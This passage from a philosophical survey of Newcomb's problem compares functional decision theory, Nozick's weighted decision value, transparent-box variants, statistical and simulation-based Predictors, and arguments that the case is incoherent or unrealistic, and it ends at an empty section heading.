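Yudkowsky's essay takes its title from the "regret of rationality", which is wishing that the reasonable choice were a different one. He would first look at which agents leave with the most money, and use that to work out what counts as reasonable. "Rational agents should WIN," he writes. To make the regret more vivid, he imagines that the visible box holds a serum with a 20 percent chance of curing one's dying daughter, and that the other box may hold one with a 95 percent chance. Many two-boxers would then be tempted to take only the second box, although the logic of the problem hasn't changed.

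The essay doesn't provide a decision rule, but Yudkowsky later published one with Nate Soares, called functional decision theory (FDT). Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains how it works and why he rejects it. An agent who follows CDT considers what would happen if she took one box, while an agent who follows FDT considers what would happen if FDT itself recommended taking one box. Here FDT is understood as a mathematical function that takes a decision problem as input and gives an act as output. The agent's act depends on that output, and so does the forecast of a Predictor who understands how the agent thinks.

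The Predictor would probably have put the million in the opaque box if the function's output were "one box", and left it empty if the output were "both boxes". FDT therefore recommends taking one box, even without an earlier resolution or advance warning. It also allows smoking when it is harmless, because a different output would not change who carries the gene.

Schwarz's first objection to FDT is a blackmail case in which the victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will happen again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. On FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse are much less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz answers that this victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He concedes that he can't prove his view from premises both sides accept.

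The low price makes refusing look especially foolish, but it also means that the case for refusing depends on a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who would pay. Suppose that ruin costs $1,000,000 and that everyone who would pay receives a demand. A policy of refusing is cheaper on average than a policy of paying $1 only if fewer than one refuser in a million receives a demand. If the blackmailer demands $10,000, refusing is cheaper as long as fewer than one refuser in a hundred receives one. The blackmailer's predictions can then be much less accurate, and refusing seems less foolish.

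Schwarz's second objection is that under FDT the agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output other than its actual one, which is like supposing that 7 + 5 is 13. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If suppositions in FDT worked this way, anything would follow from "FDT recommends two boxes", including that the opaque box holds a million dollars. The agent must instead suppose one mathematical fact to be different and leave the rest of mathematics alone, and Schwarz knows of no good account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the main open question for their theory.

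The agent also needs to know whether a different output for one problem would change the outputs for others. If it would, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other situation. Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box. Such agents could exist, so this would avoid the impossible mathematics. It wouldn't answer Schwarz's complaint about the blackmail victim, because the victim would still be comparing kinds of people instead of the two available acts.

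### Nozick's weighted sum

Instead of replacing EDT and CDT, Nozick combined them. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he argued that it would be unreasonable to have absolute confidence in either principle. Reason's *Evolution in Action*, a review of the book, describes the result as some of the evidential theory's advice mixed with some of the causal theory's. Nozick called the combined quantity *decision value*:

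DV(A) = w × V(A) + (1 − w) × U(A)

V(A) is the act's evidential value, U(A) is its causal value, and w is the weight the agent gives to the evidential value, from 0 to 1. Nozick also added a term for what an act symbolises, which an agent that cares only about money can ignore. One-boxing has the higher decision value if w times its evidential gain exceeds 1 − w times its causal loss. With a 99 percent Predictor, the figures depend on the sum in the visible box as follows:

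| | $1,000 visible | $900,000 visible |
|---|---|---|
| V(one box) | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| V(two boxes) | $11,000 | $910,000 |
| Evidential gain from one-boxing | $979,000 | $80,000 |
| Causal loss from one-boxing | $1,000 | $900,000 |
| Weight w needed for one-boxing | above 0.1% | above 91.8% |

In the usual problem, even an agent that is almost entirely a causal theorist takes one box. When the visible box holds $900,000, only an agent that gives evidential reasoning nearly all the weight does so. An agent that weights causal and evidential reasoning equally takes both boxes once the visible sum passes $490,000. This fits a point that Schmidtz and Wright emphasise in Nozick's argument. People fully confident in dominance would take both boxes even if the visible one held a single dollar, and people fully confident in the evidential calculation would leave almost a million dollars behind.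 Hardly anyone is comfortable with both choices.

The weighted sum reduces EDT's faults without removing them. On the invented figures for Fisher's gene, not smoking has an evidential advantage of 10 units and a causal disadvantage of 5, so an agent gives up smoking for no benefit if w is above one third. An agent with a w of 0.01 would smoke at these stakes, but it would abstain if the disutility of cancer were more than about 3,300 units instead of 100. The formula also doesn't determine what w should be. With $400,000 visible, an ideal agent takes one box if its w is 0.5 and both if its w is 0.3, and neither choice is a mistake by Nozick's standard. Schmidtz and Wright conclude that decision theory can't be a procedure that agents simply follow, because agents first have to judge which principle suits the case.

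### When both boxes are transparent

Gibbard and Harper's game with transparent boxes shows how far each proposal's recommendation to take one box extends. The Predictor still puts the million in a box only if it expects the player to take that box alone.

| Theory | Contents hidden | Million in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes |
| Nozick's weighted sum, with w above 0.1% | One box | Both boxes |
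| McClennen's resolute chooser, if forewarned | One box | One box |
| Viger and colleagues | One box | One box |
| Functional decision theory | One box | One box |

EDT switches to taking both boxes because an agent that can see the million learns nothing more about it by choosing. Both parts of Nozick's sum then favour taking both boxes by $1,000, so the sum does too, whatever the weights. Followers of CDT, EDT and the weighted sum would therefore all take both boxes if they saw the million. The Predictor expects this, so they nearly always find the million-dollar box empty.

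Viger and colleagues distinguish four policies that a player might bring to this game. The last column gives the average winnings if the Predictor is right 99 percent of the time about the first two kinds of player and chooses at random for the others:

| Policy | Sees the million | Sees an empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Always take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
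| Do what the Predictor expected | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Do the opposite | $1,001,000 | $0 | $500,500 |

The Predictor can't be wrong about players of the third kind or right about players of the fourth. Viger and colleagues think the fourth kind makes the transparent game contradict the stipulation that the Predictor is nearly always right. They still favour always taking one box if the number of such players is limited.

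The first policy has the highest average payoff, but it requires those who see the million to leave behind a thousand dollars they could pick up, and the one in a hundred who sees an empty box to take only that box and go home with nothing. FDT also recommends this policy, though Schwarz points out that a follower of CDT would do better in either position. Gauthier's later test would let an agent take both boxes on finding the million missing, because keeping to the plan would leave the agent worse off than never having made it. But a Predictor who knew this could leave the box empty and correctly predict that the agent would take both.

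### Whether success in one game carries over to others

Greene says that the success of evidential agents doesn't generalise, because they get rich when the boxes' contents are hidden but not when the boxes are transparent. Greene wants a "success-first" theory, one whose followers do well in both games and also smoke when smoking is harmless.

He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests a drug by giving it to some people and not to others. The theorist has to choose what to vary. If the theorist varies people's acts and keeps the forecasts the same, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more in either game. If the theorist varies the decision theory that people hold and lets the forecasts change accordingly, people whose theory recommends one box tend to get the million in either game. In the smoking case, neither change affects who has the gene, so people whose theory forbids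 smoking only lose some pleasure.

Greene prefers to vary the theories, because he finds it odd that rational people should do worse than others with equal abilities, beliefs and luck. A causal theorist who doesn't find this odd can keep varying the acts. An evidential theorist can reply, as Ahmed does, that people who see different things in the boxes don't face the same choice, so the transparent game is not a fair comparison. Greene doesn't claim to have found the right theory. He considers the proposals of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham unsatisfactory, thinks FDT might solve Meacham's problem with dates, and suspects that no theory does best in every fair test. He also notes that if the Predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, the agent's theory can't have influenced the forecast, and the test then measures whatever produced the agent.

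*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* gives a formula for a comparison much like Greene's. The formula is for a policymaker who could make everyone follow one theory, perhaps through education. Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-box forecast. The switch gains each person $1,000 and costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so the policymaker should promote CDT if Δ is below 0.001 and EDT if it is above. A Predictor that relied only on age, sex and education might be very accurate now, but its forecasts wouldn't change if people adopted a new theory. Δ would then be zero, and everyone would be $1,000 better off with CDT.

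The same work proposes a new rule, personal decision theory, on which agents should maximise their own expected result. CDT, as the work defines it, instead maximises the average result across a population. If smoking suits most people but harms a few, everyone should smoke under that version of CDT, while the few should abstain under the personal rule. The personal rule differs only slightly from Lewis's CDT, which already uses the agent's own credences, and the work suggests that some writers may have meant CDT in this way all along. In Newcomb's problem everyone gains $1,000 by taking the second box, so the personal rule recommends two-boxing and doesn't help anyone win the million.

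Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning one in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in that problem. Schwarz replies that the two sides will understand "depends" differently. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT does worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT tells him to have children. A follower of CDT in his position also exists, but has no children and so avoids the misery.

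One of Schwarz's readers objected that the case leads to an infinite regress, since the father would have needed a father with the same problem, and so on. The reader added that if the family resemblance is only probable, FDT still makes its followers more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he had meant the probable version, and that he saw no statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in it. He agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, because fewer of them face blackmail. But he would rather test a theory by how well its followers choose across a wide range of problems, however they came to face them.

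Schwarz proposes to get some of FDT's advantages by giving a causal agent different desires. He imagines a prisoner and her clone, who each get one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish follower of CDT confesses, and so does her clone. But if she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she has reason to stay silent, because that reduces their total from ten years to two if the clone is silent and leaves it at ten if the clone confesses. Likewise, a proud person who would rather be ruined than give in can refuse to pay a blackmailer and still follow CDT. Schwarz's agent would still take both of the Predictor's boxes, but Schwarz thinks such games hardly ever arise in a world like ours.

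## Whether the case is too artificial to count

Schwarz's view that such games hardly ever arise is one of several objections to the story itself. Some critics say that it leaves out information that would settle the choice. Others say that no situation could fit the description, or that one could but nobody will ever be in it. If these critics are right, the fact that an ideal agent finds the box empty may not count against the principles the agent followed. Whether the case is too artificial depends largely on how accurate the Predictor has to be. Ordinary statistics may be enough to predict 70 percent of people's choices correctly, but predicting 99.99 percent may require a working copy of the chooser's mind.

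### What "right 90 percent of the time" leaves open

When Stalnaker first heard of the problem, he thought that everyone should obviously take both boxes and saw nothing puzzling about the Predictor's record. In a recollection that Neal quotes, he explains that he expected almost everyone to take both. A Predictor could then forecast two-boxing for everybody and be right about 90 percent of the time. Stalnaker soon learned that he had misjudged people, but his lazy Predictor shows what is wrong with a bare success rate. Suppose that 900 players in a thousand take both boxes and 100 take one:

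| | Lazy Predictor | Skilled Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxers forecast correctly | 900 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| One-boxers forecast correctly | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| V(one box) | $0 | $900,000 |
| V(two boxes) | $1,000 | $101,000 |

Both Predictors are right nine times in ten, yet EDT recommends taking both boxes if the Predictor is lazy and only one if it is skilled. As Neal explains the argument, Levi (1978), in *Newcomb's many problems*, concluded from this difference that the problem has no determinate solution. EDT needs the probability of each forecast given each choice, which can't be worked out from "nearly always right" alone.

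EDT can still recommend taking both boxes even if nine in ten forecasts of each kind come true. Suppose a Predictor faces 100,000 players and forecasts one-boxing for only ten of them, nine of whom do take one box. Of the 99,990 players it predicts will take both, 9,999 take only one. There are then 10,008 one-boxers, and only nine of them find the million. On the evidential calculation, one-boxing is worth about $899 and two-boxing about $1,011.

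Levi's point is correct, but adding one sentence to the story is enough to meet it. That sentence has to state how often the Predictor is right about people who take one box and how often it is right about people who take both. Neal's version includes both figures, and with them EDT and CDT each give a definite answer.

### Two games under one name

Wolpert and Benford think the story of Newcomb's problem can describe more than one game. They imagine two players, Fearful and Realist, who interpret it differently. In Fearful's game, the player sets the probability of taking one box, and the Predictor sets how the forecast varies with the choice. The Predictor makes the forecast match the choice, so Fearful should take one box. In Realist's game, the Predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and the player sets the probability of each choice, which can't vary with the forecast, so Realist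 should take both.

Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose a player takes both boxes half the time, and the Predictor is right about either choice with probability 0.9. In 100 rounds, the Predictor will forecast two-boxing about 50 times, and the player will take both boxes in about 45 of those rounds but in only about five of the others. The choice therefore varies with the forecast, which Realist's game rules out. It can be independent of the forecast only if the player is certain to make one particular choice. The proof works for any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford consider the debate about perfect prediction a distraction. They think Newcomb's question is badly posed until someone specifies the game, and that it then has one correct answer.

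This diagnosis leads to a short argument that the story lacks causal information. Two-boxers hold that the choice doesn't depend on the forecast, so learning the forecast shouldn't change the probability of the choice. By the laws of probability, learning the choice then shouldn't change the probability of the forecast either. But if the Predictor is accurate, its forecasts are correlated with the choices. The two camps must therefore be making incompatible assumptions about what causes what.

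The weak step is the move from causes to probabilities. Two-boxers deny that either the choice or the forecast influences the other, but they can accept that the two are correlated. Similarly, a smoker can believe that smoking is a sign of Fisher's gene without believing that it changes anyone's genes. Neal makes this reply to Wolpert and Benford, and points out that Lewis's formula for CDT uses the agent's unconditional credences so that such correlations don't affect the ranking of acts.

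Reuben Stern's related proposal meets the same difficulty. Stern suggests that the two camps disagree about the nature of choice, particularly whether a person who forms an intention can act in a way that nobody could have predicted. Gallow replies in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the collection containing Stern's proposal, that this matters only to EDT. An evidential theorist who believed their choice was unpredictable would take both boxes. A causal theorist takes both either way, so they don't need to assume that their choice is unpredictable. Adding causal information doesn't end the dispute either. The story of Fisher's gene states all the relevant causes, and an evidential agent who notices no craving still gives up smoking.

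### Arguments that no situation could fit

The philosopher J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that "no conceivable kind of situation" meets all the conditions the paradox would naturally be taken to specify. His claim is most persuasive as an argument by elimination. If the Predictor succeeds because the later choice affects the earlier forecast, or because of a trick with the boxes, the choice affects the money and CDT recommends taking one box. If the Predictor succeeds by reading the chooser's character, which settles the choice in advance, Mackie thought it pointless to ask what the person should do. According to Neal, Mackie softened this last point for cases in which character doesn't fully settle the choice. A Predictor who reads character will sometimes be wrong in those cases, so Mackie's argument is much weaker against a Predictor who makes mistakes.

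Maitzen and Wilson (2003) argue that the description of Newcomb's problem fails to describe any situation because it leads to an infinite regress. The chooser is supposed to choose in circumstances that include the Predictor's forecast of how many boxes they will choose in those same circumstances. Spelling out those circumstances requires mentioning the forecast again, and so on without end. A full description of what the chooser faces would be an infinitely long sentence, which nobody could understand. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that there is no problem, and therefore no right choice.

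Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had already supplied the material for an answer. He noted that the million need only depend on the result of some process that could support a prediction, even if nobody makes one. A machine might scan people and send a pulse of current to a second machine that dispenses money. If the story contains only a scan, a pulse and a box, the circumstances no longer include a forecast about themselves, so the regress cannot start.

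In 1983 Jeffrey described Newcomb's problem as a rock on which the standard theory of rational choice might founder. By 2004 he had changed his mind about whether it involves a real decision, and he compared it to M. C. Escher's drawing of an impossible staircase, where each step looks sound but "an unbroken ascent takes you back where you started".

Slezak (2005) argues in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* that the problem is perfectly clear but contradictory, like the Liar sentence, whereas Levi considers it underspecified. Suppose a person resolves to do the opposite of whatever the Predictor forecasts, while the Predictor forecasts whatever the person resolves to do. The person has then resolved to do the opposite of what they have resolved to do. Slezak thinks the Predictor only disguises this loop, so that a chooser who seems to be playing against the Predictor is really trying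 to outguess themselves.

Slezak also rejects the usual picture in which an earlier brain state causes both the forecast and the choice. He argues that if the scan detects a state that comes before the decision, the person might still decide differently. If it detects the decision itself, the Predictor can't have filled the box beforehand without backward causation. But people often forecast each other's choices from earlier states, as when someone knows what a friend will order for dinner. The friend may still order something else, but the story allows for such errors, since Slezak's own Predictor is right only 95 percent of the time.

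The comparison with the Liar paradox fits a chooser who wants to prove the Predictor wrong, but not ordinary two-boxers. They expect the Predictor to be right, and their decision doesn't refer to the forecast, so there is no loop.

Slezak proposes an experiment that would put the problem into practice. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding to act, and a computer could use that signal to fill the box. Neal dismisses the idea because less than half a second leaves the chooser no time to think. Still, the proposal is in tension with the claim that no causal arrangement could fit the story.

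Slezak (2006) supports a "no-box" view, on which the idea of a right choice is a mistake, and counts Maitzen and Wilson, the philosophers Roy Sorensen and Graham Priest, and the late Jeffrey as fellow supporters. Burgess, in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, defends the problem's legitimacy against several of them. The surest way to settle the matter would be to describe a case that plainly could happen.

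### The demand for a real case

In his chapter of the 2018 collection, José Luis Bermúdez challenged those who take Newcomb's problem seriously to describe a decision in full and explain how a rational person could come to have the conditional probabilities it requires. Even Ahmed, who defends one-boxing, has described the problem as science fiction that no real person will ever face.

Real life seems to offer plenty of candidates for Newcomb problems. A voter has some evidence that people like them are also voting, though one vote almost never changes a result. A Calvinist who resists temptation has evidence that God long ago chose them for heaven. As Gallow explains, Bermúdez accepts that people face such choices but denies that they are Newcomb problems. Bermúdez reserves the name for cases in which EDT and CDT disagree, and he thinks that realistic cases don't qualify, because a real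 person can gather all the readily available evidence about the outcome before deciding, including evidence about their own inclinations. A voter who knows how strongly they care about the election already has most of the evidence that their own vote could give them about similar people. If the act adds no further evidence, EDT ignores the correlation, as CDT does.

This is the tickle defence again. Eells used it to defend EDT against the charge that it leads to bad choices, while Bermúdez uses it to argue that the theories never conflict outside thought experiments. He therefore has to show that the act itself never adds to the evidence the agent already has, which is a strong claim about human self-knowledge.

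### Prisoners who predict each other

Lewis had an answer to people who refuse to trust their intuitions about "goofball cases". He argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* leaves the thousand. These are one prisoner's winnings:

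| | Partner leaves their thousand | Partner takes their thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take the thousand | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and the prisoner can't affect which column applies. The only difference is that the million depends on a partner's choice rather than a forecast. Lewis removes this difference in three steps. First, the forecast doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't influence it. Second, a good way to forecast what a person will do is to put a replica of them in the same predicament and watch. Third, the most readily available replica is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner.

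The partner may be a poor replica, but the conflict doesn't need a good one. Let *a* be the prisoner's credence that the partner will leave the thousand if they leave theirs, and let *b* be the credence that the partner will take it if they take theirs:

V(leave) = $1,000,000a

V(take) = $1,000,000(1 − b) + $1,000

Leaving the money has the higher evidential value if *a* + *b* is more than 1.001, which means that the average of the two credences is above 0.5005. The same threshold applies to the boxes. A success rate alone does not determine this average. Stalnaker's lazy Predictor is always right about two-boxers and never about one-boxers, so its average is exactly 0.5, slightly too low for a conflict.

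Lewis thought that Prisoner's Dilemmas were "deplorably common in real life", but pure ones are much rarer. In a pure case, according to Neal, the two people can't care at all about each other, their reputations or whoever supplies the money, and they can't expect to meet again or fear retaliation. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, are about to flee to different countries. Each has arranged a payment of $1 million to the other, and at the last moment each learns that she could change it to a payment of $1,000 to herself.

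Neal also calculates how little evidence Alice needs for the theories to conflict. If she knows nothing special about Sue, her own choice is one more observation of how embezzlers behave. Suppose she already knows as much as if she had watched *n* other embezzlers, half of whom left the million in place. Leaving it herself raises her credence that Sue will do the same from 0.5 to 0.5 + 1/(2*n* + 2), and changing the payment lowers it by the same amount. Each shift is large enough for EDT to recommend leaving the million whenever *n* is below about a thousand. Hardly anyone has that much experience of such choices, so the choice made by Bermúdez's voter may still provide further evidence.

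### A Predictor who uses statistics

Neal responds to Bermúdez's challenge by describing a Predictor with ordinary records and a large budget. The Predictor sorts people into categories by facts it can look up or measure. One category might contain people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are shorter than 180 centimetres and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These facts needn't cause anybody to take one box or two. Groups of people differ on average in almost everything, from liking for popcorn to skill at backgammon, and it would be a strange coincidence if they all took one box equally often.

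In Neal's simplest example, 800 people in a thousand belong to category A, where 5 percent take one box, and 200 belong to category B, where 55 percent do:

| | Category A | Category B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Two-boxers | 760 | 90 | 850 |

If the Predictor forecasts whatever most people in a category do, it correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73 percent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89 percent). To make the two rates equal, it can forecast one-boxing for everyone in category B and for a random 13.9 percent of category A. Its accuracy is then 77 percent for both one-boxers and two-boxers. At that accuracy, the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking both.

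The Predictor can be much more accurate if one-boxers are concentrated in a small group. In another of Neal's examples, 10 percent of people belong to a category in which 40 percent take one box, and nobody outside it does. The Predictor can be right 94 percent of the time by predicting that nearly everyone in that category will take one box and that everyone else will take both.

The Predictor still has to learn how people in each category choose. It can't rely on asking them, since people may act differently when the money is real, so Neal's Predictor deceives a first group. It offers them the boxes, fakes a record of, say, 80 percent accuracy, perhaps by bribing people to pose as earlier players, and observes what they choose. If their choices would not allow predictions that accurate, it tries a new group with a lower figure. Eventually it should find a figure it can achieve when people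 believe it, and from then on it can show players a true record. Neal admits that there may be no such figure above the threshold, but thinks this unlikely.

Some data suggest he is right. The program in Shafir and Tversky's experiment didn't exist, but they later looked for a rule that would have predicted their participants' choices from their answers to earlier questions. A simple rule correctly predicted the choices of 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule and tested it on the same 40 people, but 70 percent is well above the threshold.

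### What the chooser is allowed to know

Bermúdez asked how a *rational chooser* could regard their own act as evidence, and accurate forecasts alone don't answer that. Neal answers that the chooser must lack certain information. Someone who knows their category and what the Predictor forecasts for it learns nothing about the box by choosing, so EDT and CDT agree. But a chooser who can't tell which category they are in, perhaps because it depends on brain volume or a gene, should trust the published accuracy whichever choice they make.

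In intermediate cases, a person may know their category but not how its members tend to choose, and their own choice is then a small sample of that tendency. Neal works through examples in which the Predictor's overall accuracy is 70 percent. If there are two equally large categories and the chooser knows nothing else about them, they should put the chance of a correct forecast at exactly 70 percent after either choice. If they know that their category contains only a fifth of the population, the figure is 63 percent. Private knowledge can have a larger effect, and in one example a person who knows they have a trait that the Predictor can't observe and only a fifth of people share should lower the figure to 56 percent.

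By Neal's strict standard, the last two cases are no longer Newcomb problems, because the chooser's estimate differs from the published accuracy. But the theories still disagree in both, since the average is well above 0.5005. They also disagree in one of his most lopsided examples, in which the chooser has definite opinions about how each category behaves. This chooser puts the chance of a correct forecast at 77 percent after taking one box and only 29 percent after taking both. On the evidential calculation, one-boxing is then worth $769,000 and two-boxing $714,000.

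A follower of Bermúdez might reply that careful people can discover their inclinations, whatever the Predictor keeps secret. Neal answers that the hidden factor may affect how people reason rather than what they want. He imagines a version of the smoking story in which everyone would enjoy smoking, and everyone knows that it is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. In interviews, smokers and non-smokers show no difference in belief or desire. The factor behind the cancer must then influence which decision rule people use, so they have no craving to notice. Eells had ruled this out on the grounds that rational people all use the correct rule. Neal replies that intelligent people have disagreed about the correct rule for decades, so many of them must be using a wrong one.

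Neal's reply to Bermúdez's argument works for ordinary human beings who are unsure which rule they will follow. It doesn't work for an ideal agent who knows its own decision theory, because that agent already knows how its reasoning will turn out and so already has the evidence its choice would have given it. Bermúdez's argument therefore still holds for such an agent.

### One forecast for everybody

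Neal doesn't think a realistic Predictor gives anyone a reason to take one box. To show this, he describes an *impersonal* version, where the Predictor makes one forecast for a whole population. It fills every opaque box if most people would take one box, and leaves them all empty if most would take both. Players learn that the share of one-boxers is either 80 percent or 20 percent, but not which.

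A player who finds the two shares equally likely, and who thinks they are a typical member of the population, will regard their own choice as a sign of the majority's. After taking one box, their credence that most people do the same is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. But within each population, the opaque boxes are either all full or all empty, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. Neal concludes that nobody can taunt the two-boxers for being poor.

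That conclusion depends on looking at one population at a time. Suppose there are two populations of a thousand people each, one with 800 one-boxers and the other with 200. Across both, 800 one-boxers get a million and 200 get nothing, for an average of $800,000, while the two-boxers average $201,000. The taunt therefore works again when we compare people across populations, as it did in the original game, where Schwarz and Ahmed disagreed about how to sort the players. The impersonal version makes the causal theorist's way of sorting people look more natural, but it doesn't refute the argument from riches.

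Neal then returns to individual forecasts with a story about a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. The players don't know what information the Predictor uses, only that it is right 80 percent of the time. A player about to take both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty but has only a vague idea why, such as that perhaps people who have read *The Divine Comedy* tend to choose one way. Neal argues that if the player knew which influences connected their choice to the forecast, they would see that they should take both boxes, as most people see that they should smoke in Fisher's story. Since this would be true whatever the influences were, the player should take both boxes even without knowing them. He suspects that people take one box because there are too many possibilities to picture, and that uncertainty encourages the quasi-magical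 thinking that Shafir and Tversky described.

An evidential theorist will not accept the step from "best whatever the influences are" to "best when one doesn't know them", because it is the dominance argument in another form. In response to a similar argument, Ahmed has objected that a person who learns the causes faces a different problem, since the act no longer tells them anything about the box. Neal's realistic Predictor shows that the conflict between the theories could arise. It also makes the causal theorist's case easier to picture, but it does not independently prove that case.

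Neal reads the Prisoner's Dilemma in the same way. Sue is no better a replica of Alice than of any other embezzler, so her choice is like a single prediction made for a whole group. He agrees with Lewis that Alice should take the thousand.

### Prediction by copying the chooser

Statistics can give a Predictor only limited accuracy, because a person's decision may depend on an old memory that happens to surface or a pencil that breaks during a calculation. Neal argues that accuracy of around 99.99 percent would require a detailed simulation of the chooser's thoughts and surroundings, which is far beyond present technology. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether a good enough one is possible.

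If the predictor works by duplicating the chooser's thinking in a simulation, and if anything that duplicates a person's thinking is also conscious, the simulated chooser will face simulated boxes and wonder what to do. Neither the person nor the copy can tell which one they are. Lewis proposed replicas as ideal predictors in 1979, but he didn't mention that a chooser might be the replica.

For an agent in this position, the choice may well affect the contents of the box. If the agent is the real person, leaving the second box costs $1,000. If the agent is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the Predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With an even chance of being either, the causal advantage of one-boxing is:

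0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends one box, as EDT does. The argument does not need even odds, because one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the agent's credence in being the simulation is above one in 1,001. The agent does have to care what happens to the real person. Neal thinks that it would, since the two have almost the same thoughts and neither is sure which one it is. A simulation that cared only about its own fate would gain nothing from either choice, so the agent would reason as in the ordinary problem and take both boxes. According to Neal, someone who doubts that a simulation could be conscious should also take both boxes, because that person knows that they are not a simulation.

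### Which complaint is left

Once the story gives the Predictor's accuracy for each choice separately, the complaint about missing information fails, however accurate the Predictor is. The complaint that no situation could fit the story is strongest against a perfect Predictor. Neal sets that case aside because he can't see how such a Predictor could exist or how anyone could be sure that it did. If Neal is right about simulation, the complaint also succeeds against a nearly perfect Predictor. The story requires the chooser to be certain that the forecast came first, and without that certainty the two theories no longer conflict. This part of his case is less secure than the rest, because it depends on a disputed view of consciousness and on simulation being the only way to predict so accurately.

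Statistical prediction could perhaps reach 70 or 80 percent accuracy for most populations and over 90 for some, well above the threshold of 50.05 percent, so the remaining objection is that the case is unlikely to occur. Neal himself expects cost, practical difficulty and ethics to keep anyone from building his Predictor. It is a further question whether a case that could happen but probably won't can count against a principle. Realistic accuracy is also well below the near-certainty that Nozick wanted.

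## From a strange case to a failure of principle

If a Predictor accurate enough to set EDT and CDT against each other could exist, Newcomb's problem can test general principles even if nobody ever faces it. The argument that a principle fails the test has four steps:

1. The defenders of a principle say that every rational agent must follow it in every choice.
2. An ideal agent that follows the principle without error makes a certain choice in Newcomb's problem.
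3. That choice is wrong.
4. So the principle is false, or holds only for some choices, or depends on a more basic principle that makes an exception here.

One-boxers use this argument against dominance, because an agent who follows dominance leaves with only $1,000. Two-boxers use it against maximising expected utility with conditional credences, because an agent who does so gives up $1,000 for nothing. Each camp can accept the form of the other's argument but deny that the agent's choice is wrong.

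A related argument doesn't require knowing which choice is wrong. Dominance, limited as Nozick proposed to states that the acts don't influence, requires taking both boxes, while maximising conditional expected utility requires taking only one. Nobody can do both, so if rationality never demands the impossible, at least one of the principles doesn't hold for every choice. This argument is harder to reject because its only other assumption is that the case is possible, but it doesn't show which principle to give up.

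### Who has drawn the conclusion

Jeffrey's 1983 remark about the rock concerned Bayesianism, the view that rational agents maximise expected utility and have credences that obey the laws of probability. Slezak (1998), in *Rational Decision Theory*, quotes it alongside two similar verdicts. Resnik wrote in 1987 that the paradox "has shaken decision theory to its foundations", and Campbell wrote in 1985 that such paradoxes "cast in doubt our understanding of rationality". In 1993 Nozick hoped, more modestly, to "formulate a broadened decision theory" that could deal with the problem. This implies that existing theories were too narrow, but not that the whole subject was unsound.

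*Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory*, a 1984 Stanford dissertation, concludes more narrowly that dominance gives the rational answer and that the problem is therefore a counterexample to Jeffrey's theory, though it still credits the theory with many merits. This is easier to defend than what Resnik and Campbell wrote, because both EDT and CDT are theories of maximising expected utility and differ only over which probabilities to use. A case where they give different answers therefore doesn't by itself discredit expected utility maximisation.

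Slezak also compares the problem with the paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg, in which people's choices conflict with utility theory. Defenders of the theory can blame those choices on human weakness, but they can't use that explanation when an ideal agent finds the opaque box empty.

### Giving up one principle

The simplest conclusion is that one of the two principles is false. Causal theorists reject maximising conditional expected utility, and evidential theorists such as Ahmed reject dominance when the acts are evidence about the states. Both can explain why the principle they reject seemed plausible, since it gives the right answer in nearly every decision people actually make.

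The best objection is that Newcomb's problem will persuade only those who already agree. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* lists the ways of responding to such challenges to EDT and calls one of them "stonewalling", which it illustrates with "Just one box for me, thank you." Someone who says this doesn't accept that one-boxing is wrong, so they have no counterexample to answer. Two-boxers respond in much the same way to the taunt that one-boxers end up richer. Each camp therefore needs support from other cases, and those cases don't all favour the same side. The smoking gene counts against EDT, while the seller who predicts her customers counts against CDT.

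### Limits on where the principles apply

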